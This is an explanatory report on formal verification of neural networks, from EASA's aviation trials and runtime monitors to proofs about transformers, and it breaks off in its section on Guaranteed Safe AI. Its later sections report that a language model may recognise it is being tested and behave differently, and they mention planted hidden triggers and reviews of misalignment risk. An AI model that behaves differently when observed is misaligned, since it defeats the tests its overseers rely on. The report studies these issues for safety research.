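The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Their report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), was published in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. The network does not steer the aircraft, but an error could delay a repair.

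The network's input is sensor data from several successive moments. Collins gave three such estimators to the verifier competition and proposed three kinds of property for them, which Ladner and colleagues describe.

The first is robustness. If f(x) is the estimated life for the recorded readings x, small errors in the readings should not change it much:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in the chosen readings.

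Collins chose 2 to 16 readings at a time and let them change by 5 to 40 per cent. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives a more general version of the property, in which the output f(x′) must stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The property holds if the larger of f(x′) − u(x) and l(x) − f(x′) is never positive, so the verifier has only one quantity to bound.

Monotonicity expresses engineering knowledge, for example that more wear should never lengthen the estimated life. Collins stated it around recorded points, with shifts of 5 to 20 per cent. Because the recorded point x is fixed, f(x) is a constant, and an ordinary verifier can check that the estimate at a shifted point, f(x′), never exceeds it. This is weaker than full monotonicity because it doesn't compare shifted points with each other. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at the recorded readings, 80 when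 the wear indicator is 10 per cent higher, and 90 when it is 20 per cent higher. The network passes, although its estimate rises between the last two points as the wear gets worse.

If-then properties resemble the rules for the collision-avoidance networks. They require the estimated life to lie in a given range whenever certain inputs lie in given ranges.

In 2026 the competition's best tools proved 45 of the 62 properties and refuted the other 17. A refuted property does not necessarily indicate a defect in the estimator, because Collins picked the recorded points at random and made some of the changes large. An engineer would still have to decide which failures matter.

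Engineers would also want stability and monotonicity to hold for every input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced these global requirements with local ones at the test data points. They left calculating how much is lost by this to future work.

ForMuLA was a trial that produced a report. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The report does not recommend any particular tool.

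A developer can also build monotonicity into the network. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* describes networks that estimate remaining life and whose output can only fall over time. One way to guarantee monotonicity is to train a network g whose slope always stays between −2 and 2, then output g(x) + 2x. The slope of the sum is never negative, so the output never decreases as x increases. Using g(x) − 2x instead gives an output that never increases. The guarantee covers every input and still holds after retraining, without a verifier.

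### What the rules require

As of late 2026, formal proof is an option in European aviation guidance, and the binding rules are still drafts. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present.

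In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects evidence including clear requirements, robustness testing and monitoring in service, with effort proportionate to the risk. The paper does not mention formal proof. However, according to Cofer, ForMuLA proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way for applicants to show that they meet an objective. EASA also linked the project to identifying formal methods as an efficient way to meet its certification objectives.

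EASA also planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022 with partners including Airbus Protect and the verification company Numalis. MLEAP examined speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that research was still needed to find workable ways to comply with several areas of the guidance.

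The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, and Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* described it as still under development in 2026. In Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, developers train a network on data that represent its intended operating conditions, show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour, implement it, and check that the implementation preserves the network's properties. Proofs would mainly help show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* announced a presentation on the use of formal methods in the draft standard.

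The US Federal Aviation Administration has started from the other end. It is learning from individual applications and plans broader standards afterwards.

The EU's AI Act does not require proofs either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Both certified radii and test results could be part of the evidence. For aircraft, the requirement applies through aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council approved changes to the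 Act in June.

### Where a proof would count

Cofer suggests two ways to get a first network approved, one of which is to choose a function whose failure has only minor consequences. The developer can then test the network as a black box against its requirements, and doesn't need a proof.

The other option is to choose a simple network, with a few sensor readings as inputs and a known range for each. Such a network could in principle perform even a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The developer would have to show that it has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer says that complex networks cannot yet meet these objectives.

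This leaves a narrow role for proofs. Cofer also notes that simple functions such as ACAS Xu, which still uses lookup tables, don't need machine learning, since a network only saves memory or computing time. Machine learning is most useful for vision, where verification is hardest. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models.

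Simple networks sometimes also allow an easier method. A developer can round every input to a point in the training data, so that the network only receives inputs that someone has checked. This may be practical with five coarse inputs, but it is infeasible with an image.

If rounding is too crude, the developer has to bound the error between test points. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a Collins method that aims to do this with mathematical certainty instead of statistical confidence. A simple bound shows what such a proof needs. Suppose the error at every test point is at most e, and every possible input lies within a distance r of a test point. If the network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the correct answer by at most M, then the error is at most

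e + (K + M)r

everywhere. A verifier can supply K. M has to come from knowledge of the physics, and no analysis of the network can provide it.

The first approvals may be for simple functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be runway overrun warnings for pilots, followed by traffic detection. Overrun warnings depend on braking distance, and researchers have already evaluated the monotonicity of a network that estimates it. There is no public evidence that an applicant has submitted such an analysis to EASA.

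### Guarding an unverified network

Another option is runtime assurance, which leaves the network unverified but stops it from causing harm. A monitor checks each of the network's commands, and a simpler controller takes over if a command could make the system unsafe. Seshia and colleagues recommended this as a fallback in 2016.

For instance, the machine in the stability example multiplies its distance x from the target by 1.2 at each step and adds a command between −0.7 and 0.7. Suppose x must stay between −3 and 3. The fallback controller issues the command −0.7x, limited to the same −0.7 to 0.7 range. From x = 3, it moves the machine to 1.2 × 3 − 0.7 = 2.9, and it also keeps the machine within bounds from any other point in the safe range.

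Suppose a network now chooses the command u. Before the command takes effect, the monitor calculates 1.2x + u. If the result lies between −3 and 3, the monitor accepts the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. The next state is therefore safe whichever of the two is in control, and this proof holds for a network of any size.

| What needs proof or evidence | If the network is verified | If a monitor guards it |
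|---|---|---|
| Network | It meets the specification for every permitted input | Nothing |
| Monitor | No monitor | It accepts only commands that lead to a state from which the fallback is safe |
| Fallback controller | No fallback | It keeps the system safe from every such state |
| Model of the machine | Needed for claims about the whole system | Needed for the monitor and the fallback |
| After retraining | A new proof | The old proof still holds |

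Like the stability proofs, the guarantee depends on the model. If the true multiplier is 1.3, full power at x = 3 moves the machine to 3.2, outside the safe range. The sensors also have to measure x correctly, and the switch has to work in time.

Collins and Boeing flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with a monitor of this kind and published a paper on it in 2022. In the system Cofer describes, the test aircraft receives the other aircraft's position by radio. A neural network and a backup planner each propose a way to avoid it. The monitor predicts where both aircraft would go under each plan, then selects a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a network the team had deliberately made defective. They show that the design can work, but a few encounters can't prove that the backup plan is always safe.

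Cofer and two colleagues also used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The developers would have to correct this behaviour and verify the network again, unless the system had a monitor that could switch to the backup planner.

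The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the network. A computer predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Runtime assurance works only if a safe fallback exists and the monitor can detect when it is needed. An aircraft can usually turn away or climb. But if a car's network fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same network will miss the pedestrian too, so the monitor needs an independent sensor. The monitor also does not improve the network's own performance. If the network always pushed outwards, the example machine would be safe but would stay near the edge of its range.

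### Amazon's checks on single answers

Amazon sells a related kind of check for language models, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock service. The checks compare a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy, such as its rules on parental leave. Amazon announced them in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025.

The customer first uploads the policy. A language model translates it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect, test and correct. Suppose the policy grants leave to anyone who works full time and has been with the company for more than 12 months. The translated rule is

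eligible = full-time and (months > 12).

When an employee writes "I've worked here full time for two years, can I take leave?" and the chatbot answers "yes", language models translate the exchange into the same variables. Full-time is true, months is 24, and the claim to check is that eligible is true. A logic solver then checks whether the claim follows from the rule and the facts. If the claim contradicts them, the service reports it as invalid. If the rule and the facts neither imply the claim nor rule it out, for example because the employee had not said whether they work full time, the service reports that the claim could be true under further conditions. The customer's own software determines how the result is used.

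The solver's step is a proof, but the translations it relies on can be wrong. The first can misstate the policy. If the policy means 12 months of full-time work, the rule above wrongly approves someone who worked part time for two years and went full time last week. The customer may not notice this error among hundreds of rules. The second translation can misread the conversation, for instance by assigning "since March" to the wrong year. The solver also doesn't check parts of an answer that match no variable. And if the policy document is out of date, the check will confirm outdated answers even when both translations are correct.

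To catch some of these errors, the service translates each exchange several times and reports it as ambiguous if too few of the translations agree. This check can miss a mistake that several models make. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is a measured success rate. At 99 per cent, about 10,000 of every million verdicts would be wrong.

A "valid" verdict covers only one answer, and the same language model may give the next employee a wrong one. Like the aircraft monitor, the method works with models far too large to verify because it does not require proving anything about the model. The aircraft monitor reads positions and speeds as numbers, whereas Amazon's needs another learned system to interpret the text.

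### Databases, cars and other trials

Outside aviation, databases offer some of the clearest specifications. A learned index is a network that predicts where a database has stored a record, and the stored data determine the right answer. One index in the research literature needs about 150,000 input ranges to cover every possible key. The original design uses several networks in a tree, where one network's output determines which runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this, so the proposers trained a single larger network for the verifier competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe.

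For records that already exist, database developers can also use a method that takes less computation than a proof. They can run the network on every stored key, note the largest error, and always search that far on either side of the prediction. A proof adds a guarantee only for keys that are not in the database.

In cars, runtime guards have come closer to use in products than proofs about neural networks have. Nvidia offers carmakers a driving system that runs a conventional safety program alongside an end-to-end neural network. Public descriptions of the system do not show that anyone has proved the conventional program safe. Published work on verifying the networks is smaller in scale. In one study, researchers used Marabou to test how lidar noise affects a parking controller. With more noise, the controller's output was often to stay still, which would leave time to hand control to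 the driver.

Other groups have verified small networks for elevators and the networks inside a fault detector for satellites. In the satellite case they could not verify the whole detector, because its designers had not built it with verification in mind. The Israeli defence company Elbit Systems has worked with the Hebrew University on a fire detector whose confidence should not fall as a fire-like signal gets stronger.

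Companies that want to do this can use commercial tools. Since its 2026 release, MathWorks' software has included an example that verifies the competition's properties of the ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, the closed-source verifier from the French state research body CEA, came third in the 2026 competition. A draft technical specification from ISO/IEC, the international standards organisations, lists formal methods among the ways to check AI systems. These tools and the draft specification show only that companies could use proofs, not that they do.

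### What is known about deployment

The known cases of proofs about neural networks reach only the first two of four levels.

| Level | Publicly known examples |
|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Parking controller, elevator networks, database networks |
| Industrial trial | Bearing-life estimator, Boeing's collision-avoidance network, Elbit's fire detector |
| Evidence in an approval | None |
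| Routine use in a product | None |

This table excludes Amazon's checks, although they are a commercial product, because their proofs are about answers rather than the model that produces them. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

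Some uses of verification may never have been made public. Applicants do not normally publish the evidence they give to an aviation authority, and defence companies publish even less. A company that verifies a neural network used in a database before releasing it has no reason to tell anyone.

In civil aviation, the lack of public reports of products relying on a proof is fairly strong evidence that none do. EASA's general rules and the industry standard are unfinished, and both Collins and the companies that sell verifiers would have good reason to advertise the first approval that relied on a proof. The lack of reports is weaker evidence of non-use in databases and other internal software, which nobody has to approve, and in railways and medical devices, where there is little public information about how companies verify learned components. US regulators have authorised more than a thousand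 medical devices that use AI. The public summaries usually report accuracy on patient data but may leave out other evidence that the maker submitted.

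## Language models: what has been proved about transformers

The language models behind chatbots are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and the network's layers combine these lists to predict the next token. These models are hard to verify because they multiply uncertain quantities together, which makes their outputs hard to bound, and because nobody can state precisely which texts a model must never write.

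### Why attention is hard to bound

The difficult part of a transformer is attention, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens. An attention head computes a query q for the current token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j it can use. It then calculates

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ,

where d is the number of entries in the query. The second step, called softmax, turns the scores sⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1.

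A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights. In an attention head, the query and the keys all depend on the text, so a verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers. Suppose q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. The product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.25 to 2.25. The first verifier for transformers, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, encloses each product between two linear functions. If x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′, then

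l′x + ly − ll′ ≤ xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′.

In the example, the lower limit is exactly 0.75, but the upper limit is 1.25 + t, which reaches 1.75, so the proved range is four times as wide as the true one. Every attention score in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a sum of 64 such products.

Softmax adds another difficulty because its weights must sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second cannot exceed 0.3, and the first token always has the largest weight. A verifier that ignores the sum cannot prove this.

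Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the products are the harder obstacle. If the values are fixed and each score has a known range, sorting the values is enough to find a head's largest possible output. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is also quick to compute. But if the query and one key can both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always estimate the worst case to within half a per cent of the output's range once the score can vary by between about 1 and 2.

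These results concern the worst possible heads. Ataei also built a method that bounds the scores and the values together and tested it on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. The method's bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

### No formula for harm

Language models are hard to verify partly because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out that a verifier which can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine for which verification methods already exist. However, their translation covers only a single layer, and it runs the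 model on every combination of two texts up to a chosen length, so the number of runs still grows exponentially with that length.

Specifying the output is even harder. "Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas" can be a useful warning or an instruction, depending on the conversation, so no rule about the words alone can separate the two. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) state in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

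Most researchers have therefore returned to proving local robustness, now against small changes to a text. One version lets the embedding of each token vary within a small distance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the distance they usually use is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The proof then covers infinitely many embeddings, but only those of the original sentence correspond to actual text.

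Another version lets each word be replaced by any synonym on a list. If each of 20 words has five options, this covers 5^20 real sentences, or about 95 trillion. Ataei showed that the exact worst case for one attention head is still easy to find. It requires only the scores between each option for the query and each option for the other words, which is 475 scores in this example. The shortcut fails at the next layer, where the numbers at every position depend on the whole sentence.

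Verifiers usually replace each list of substitute words with the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all its words. A proof for this region covers every listed substitution, but most points in the region don't correspond to a word, so a counterexample may not correspond to an actual sentence.

Robustness to listed synonyms is a weak substitute for the requirement people care about. WordNet, a standard dictionary for such experiments, gives eight senses for "culture", and a synonym for one sense can change the meaning of a sentence that uses another. The lists also leave out paraphrases that change the word order. A model that gives a dangerous answer to a request and to all its listed variants still counts as perfectly robust.

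### Sentiment classifiers with one to three layers

Shi and colleagues verified transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained models with one to three layers and left out part of a normalisation step because the bounds were tighter without it. For ten Yelp reviews, they changed the embedding of one word at a time and calculated the largest distance it could move with the verifier still able to prove that the answer stayed the same. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changed the answer.

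| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The three models are about equally robust by the last measure, but the proved distance falls from 48 per cent of that measure to 7 per cent, because each layer multiplies together the overestimated ranges from the layer before it. On a second collection of reviews, the share falls more slowly, from 69 to 29 per cent. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a widely used language model of the time, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

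The next major tool was DeepT, presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021). It represents a set of possible values as a centre plus a sum of shared uncertain terms, so that errors with a common source can cancel. It also uses the fact that the softmax weights add up to 1. It proved distances that were on average 28 times larger than those of the earlier method, and it could prove that a classifier's answer stayed the same under synonym replacements throughout a sentence. The task was still sentiment classification. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) identified only two lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment.

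Other researchers avoided having to verify the attention mechanism by verifying only a small classifier that takes a whole sentence as a single list of numbers, as in the verifier competition. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who developed this approach, described a problem they call the embedding gap. A region that is easy to define numerically may contain few real paraphrases of a sentence and may include sentences with a different meaning.

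In 2026 bounds for full transformers were still improving. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that their method's advantage over earlier ones grew with the number of layers. But new verifiers, such as the one in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), still worked on classifiers for tasks such as sentiment analysis. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools keep all the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* spreads them over several, using methods from the training of large models.

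### GPT-2, one layer at a time

More recently, researchers have tried to prove facts about what happens inside a language model. This work builds on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal calculations. A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate one layer using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

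The labels describe the imitation, so they are informative about the model only if the imitation is accurate. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied two kinds of imitation. A sparse autoencoder takes the numbers that pass from one layer to the next and is trained to reproduce them. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward part, the ordinary neural network that follows attention.

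They first looked for wording changes that most altered which 20 features were the most active. The next table shows roughly how many of the original 20 stayed in the top 20 for the sparse autoencoders, averaged over the layers.

| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 |
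| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 9 | 7 |

In one example, Gemma 2 2B is given the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". Four of the eight most active features for "culture" concern biology. Ladner and Althoff allowed changes such as "somebody" for "someone" and found a point in the resulting region where all four dropped out of the top eight. A person screening requests by these features might then let this one through. However, the point is a mixture of the values that different wordings produce and need not correspond to a real sentence.

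An attack shows only that the features can change at least this much. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff put the layer and its transcoder side by side in one network that outputs the difference between them. A verifier then looks for the smallest δ it can prove in

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the set H,

where MLP is the feed-forward part, TC the transcoder, and the limit applies to every output number. For an autoencoder, the difference is between h and its reconstruction. The calculation is feasible because the imitation has only one nonlinear layer, so the verifier can bound that layer and merge the linear steps around it into a single matrix. The experiments ran on a laptop.

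For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the researchers typically proved a δ below 1, which is about as much as changes of wording shift the model's own values. The proved gap was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds are not the only cause. The researchers consider the imitations at later layers too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with a method similar to certified training cut the proved gap by about 90 per cent.

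The same bounds show which features must stay in the top 20. Suppose only the top two matter, and the verifier has proved these ranges for four features:

| Feature | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Suppose features A, B and C each have a range of possible values. If only B can reach A's lowest value, A always stays in the top two. If both A and C can reach B's lowest value, B might drop out. On layer 6 of GPT-2, this test can guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features will stay there, even after retraining. Much of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases, and an accurate imitation of an unstable model has to be unstable too.

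These proofs start from the set H of values at each layer rather than from the text, because verifiers cannot yet carry a set of sentences through the whole model without the bounds becoming too wide. Ladner and Althoff built H from the values they observed when they ran samples through the model, so a sentence outside the sample may produce values outside H. They propose to close this gap by proving that everything each block can output lies within the set already verified for the next. For this to work at layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set would have to be about five times larger. The layer-by-layer method extends to the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

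Zhang and colleagues instead asked whether an attention head in GPT-2 gives the most weight to the same token throughout a small region around a text. Their method keeps products as polynomials in the uncertain quantities. For example, it stores the product of 1 + t and 1 − t as 1 − t², which directly gives the exact upper limit of 1.

| Model and layer | Certified | No counterexample found | CROWN |
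|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |

The first row is a proof in the usual sense. For layers after the first, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers with a linear function. They estimate the error by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 2. An attack on 450 test cases, 150 of them from GPT-2, found no violation, which is evidence of correctness but not a guarantee. The method took about 45 minutes per text on the larger model.

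The first-layer proofs can add to earlier interpretability research, which had found two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. Within the smallest radius they tried, they could certify one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. At four times that radius, they could certify neither.

### Adding up the likely answers

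The largest language models with proved properties have up to 70 billion parameters, and the proofs do not require bounds on attention. Wadhwa and colleagues fix one prompt and bound the probability that the model's answer meets a requirement. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a program can explore the answers one token at a time, starting with the most likely.

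Suppose the requirement is that the answer contain no email address from a certain list. After the program has explored some of the possible answers, complete answers without a listed address account for 70 per cent of the probability, answers with one for 20 per cent, and beginnings of answers it has not yet explored for the other 10 per cent. The chance of meeting the requirement is then between 70 and 80 per cent. More exploration narrows this range, and the range is valid whenever the program stops.

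For each task, the experiments placed requests inside 300 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the model met the requirement less than 90 per cent of the time, and as safe otherwise.

| Model | Toxic language: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
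| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Checking a prompt took about two minutes. The method is better at proving that a model misbehaves than that it behaves well, and a prompt it labels "safe" may still produce a violation one time in ten. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, about two dozen words, because longer answers have too many likely variants to explore. A model that becomes dangerous only at the fortieth token would therefore pass the check.

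These requirements raise the specification problem again. The list of addresses is exact, but toxic language is scored by another neural network, Detoxify, and an answer fails if its score reaches 0.5. The proof is therefore about Detoxify's scores rather than toxicity itself. It also covers only one prompt, and does not extend to rewordings of the same request. Wadhwa and colleagues can sample prompts at random and make a statistical statement about a whole collection, for example that with 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of their privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models.

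They also used the method to test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. They sampled two models' reasoning in which the drafted code passed the security check, then bounded the probability that the final code would pass. In 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, they proved that the final code would fail the check more than one time in ten, even though the draft had passed.

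### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If a model is small enough, one can prove its accuracy by running it on every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) whether understanding how a model works makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest number in a short list. In the main version, the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

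Running the model on every possible list proves an accuracy of more than 99 per cent. A shorter proof relies on the model giving most of its attention to the largest number in the list and copying it. Because the attention head's output is a weighted average, the worst lists contain at most three different numbers. This leaves about 64^3 cases, or 262,144, and still proves an accuracy well over 90 per cent. Even shorter proofs replace the model's weight matrices with simple patterns and bound the difference. The better ones prove an accuracy of a little more than 80 per cent, and others far less.

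Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of how the model works. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. This suggests using proofs to test interpretability explanations, because an explanation that omits something important yields a poor bound.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that no explanation covers. Suppose a simple pattern explains most of a calculation but leaves 32 errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the total error is usually around 0.6, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 3.2. In a model with many layers, these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer, which Gross and colleagues name as the key challenge for their approach.

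For this reason, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to replace proofs with estimates. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Their method, called heuristic argument, is to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. In the example above, this would give an estimated error of around 0.6 unless there was a reason to think the signs agreed.

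The same reasoning applies to rare failures. Suppose a model causes harm only if two internal checks both fail, and each fails on one input in a thousand. From these figures alone, one can prove only that harm occurs on at most one input in a thousand. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of one in a million. If both checks fail on the same unusual inputs, the estimate is a thousand times too low and stays wrong until somebody notices the connection. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a model creates this kind of connection.

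Nobody has yet applied heuristic arguments to the safety of a large model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular, very unlikely token. Extrapolating from the model's internal values, the approach closer to heuristic arguments, did better than random sampling but worse than searching for inputs that produce the token and correcting for the search.

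### What developers rely on

There is no public theorem about how a frontier model behaves. Developers who argue that a model is safe enough to release rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), for example, reports how often the models took improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Such tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. Unlike an image classifier, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently outside the test. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated.

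Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

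Interpretability could in principle supply stronger evidence, but Anthropic's team has moved away from the kind of explanation that compact proofs need. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms has turned out to be difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic uses them as a basis for monitors in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

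## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to extend proofs to advanced systems

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliable safety testing of frontier models before release has become harder. Some researchers want stronger evidence than testing provides, but do not expect anyone to verify such models directly. They propose proving that a model's actions are safe without verifying the model itself.

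*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name. Its 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, first author of the 2016 verification agenda; Clark Barrett, who worked on the verifier Reluplex; and Christian Szegedy, whose group discovered adversarial examples.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Under this proposal, an AI's output takes effect only if it comes with a proof of safety. The proof requires three components besides the AI:

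- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification in that world model

In a simple case, the verifier has to show:

*For every world w that the model allows, the probability of harm after action a is at most p.*

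The verifier does not have to bound the network's function f, as it would in a proof about the network's weights, so the AI can be of any size and nobody has to understand how it works. The proof also covers the consequences of the AI's outputs, which a proof about f does not, but it requires somebody to supply a model of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that, in some domains, the world model will be easier to explain than the AI. They give the example of chess, whose rules are simpler than a program that plays it well.

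The model must also represent uncertainty. Engineers can assign a probability to an event whose odds they know, such as a pump failing. When they don't know the odds, as with a stranger's next move, the model lists everything the stranger might do, and the proof has to hold for each possibility.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

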